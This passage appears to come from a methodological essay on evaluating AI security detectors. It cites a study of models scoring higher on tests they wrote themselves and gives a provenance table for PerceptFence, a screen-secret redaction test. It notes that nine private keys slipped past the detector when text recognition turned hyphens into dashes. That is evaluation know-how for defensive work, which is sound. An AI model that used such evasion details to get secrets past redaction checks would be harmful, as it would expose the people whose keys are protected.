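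Some evidence suggests that labels deserve attention before wording. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, had seven models write tests in mathematics and language understanding, then answer their own and each other's questions. Compared with their results on human-written tests, the models gained on their own tests by an average of 10% of a typical model's score in mathematics and 6% in language understanding. Yuan and colleagues measured three causes separately and gave each one's share of the total:

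| Cause | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the key, which the model repeats | 67% | 80% |
| Choice of questions | 18% | 11% |
| Style of writing | 15% | 9% |

Rewording the questions would therefore have removed little of the bias, though the shares may differ for attack detection.

### A provenance record

Readers can judge these remedies only if they know who wrote each part of a test and when. A short table, such as this one for PerceptFence's test on rendered screens, is enough to show this.

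| Part | Who wrote it | From what | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Claude drafted the generator, and Negi and Beshane ran it | Eight invented screen types, with secrets in real providers' formats | Split into familiar and held-out types before any measurement |
| Labels | The generator recorded each secret it planted | The same screens, keeping only secrets that the checker could find before redaction | During generation and text recognition |
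| Detector | Negi and Beshane wrote the older rules, and Claude drafted four new groups | 120 development screens of the five familiar types | Frozen before the final test |
| Judge | Negi and Beshane wrote the checker | Their own methods for undoing disguises | Before this test, with no changes for it |
| Changes after results | None reported | – | – |

The "changes" row matters because the final test revealed faults. Nine of 26 private keys got through when the text-recognition software turned hyphens into long dashes. Negi and Beshane reported this without patching the rules.

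The "labels" row shows another way the test depends on the checker. The checker could not find 592 of the 1,560 planted secrets in the recognised text, so the test left them out. A language model might still have reconstructed some of them, and the test can't show whether PerceptFence would have removed those.

If developers change a detector after seeing results, they should also record its score from before the change. For AgentTrust, that score would be the frozen rules' accuracy on the 630 actions.
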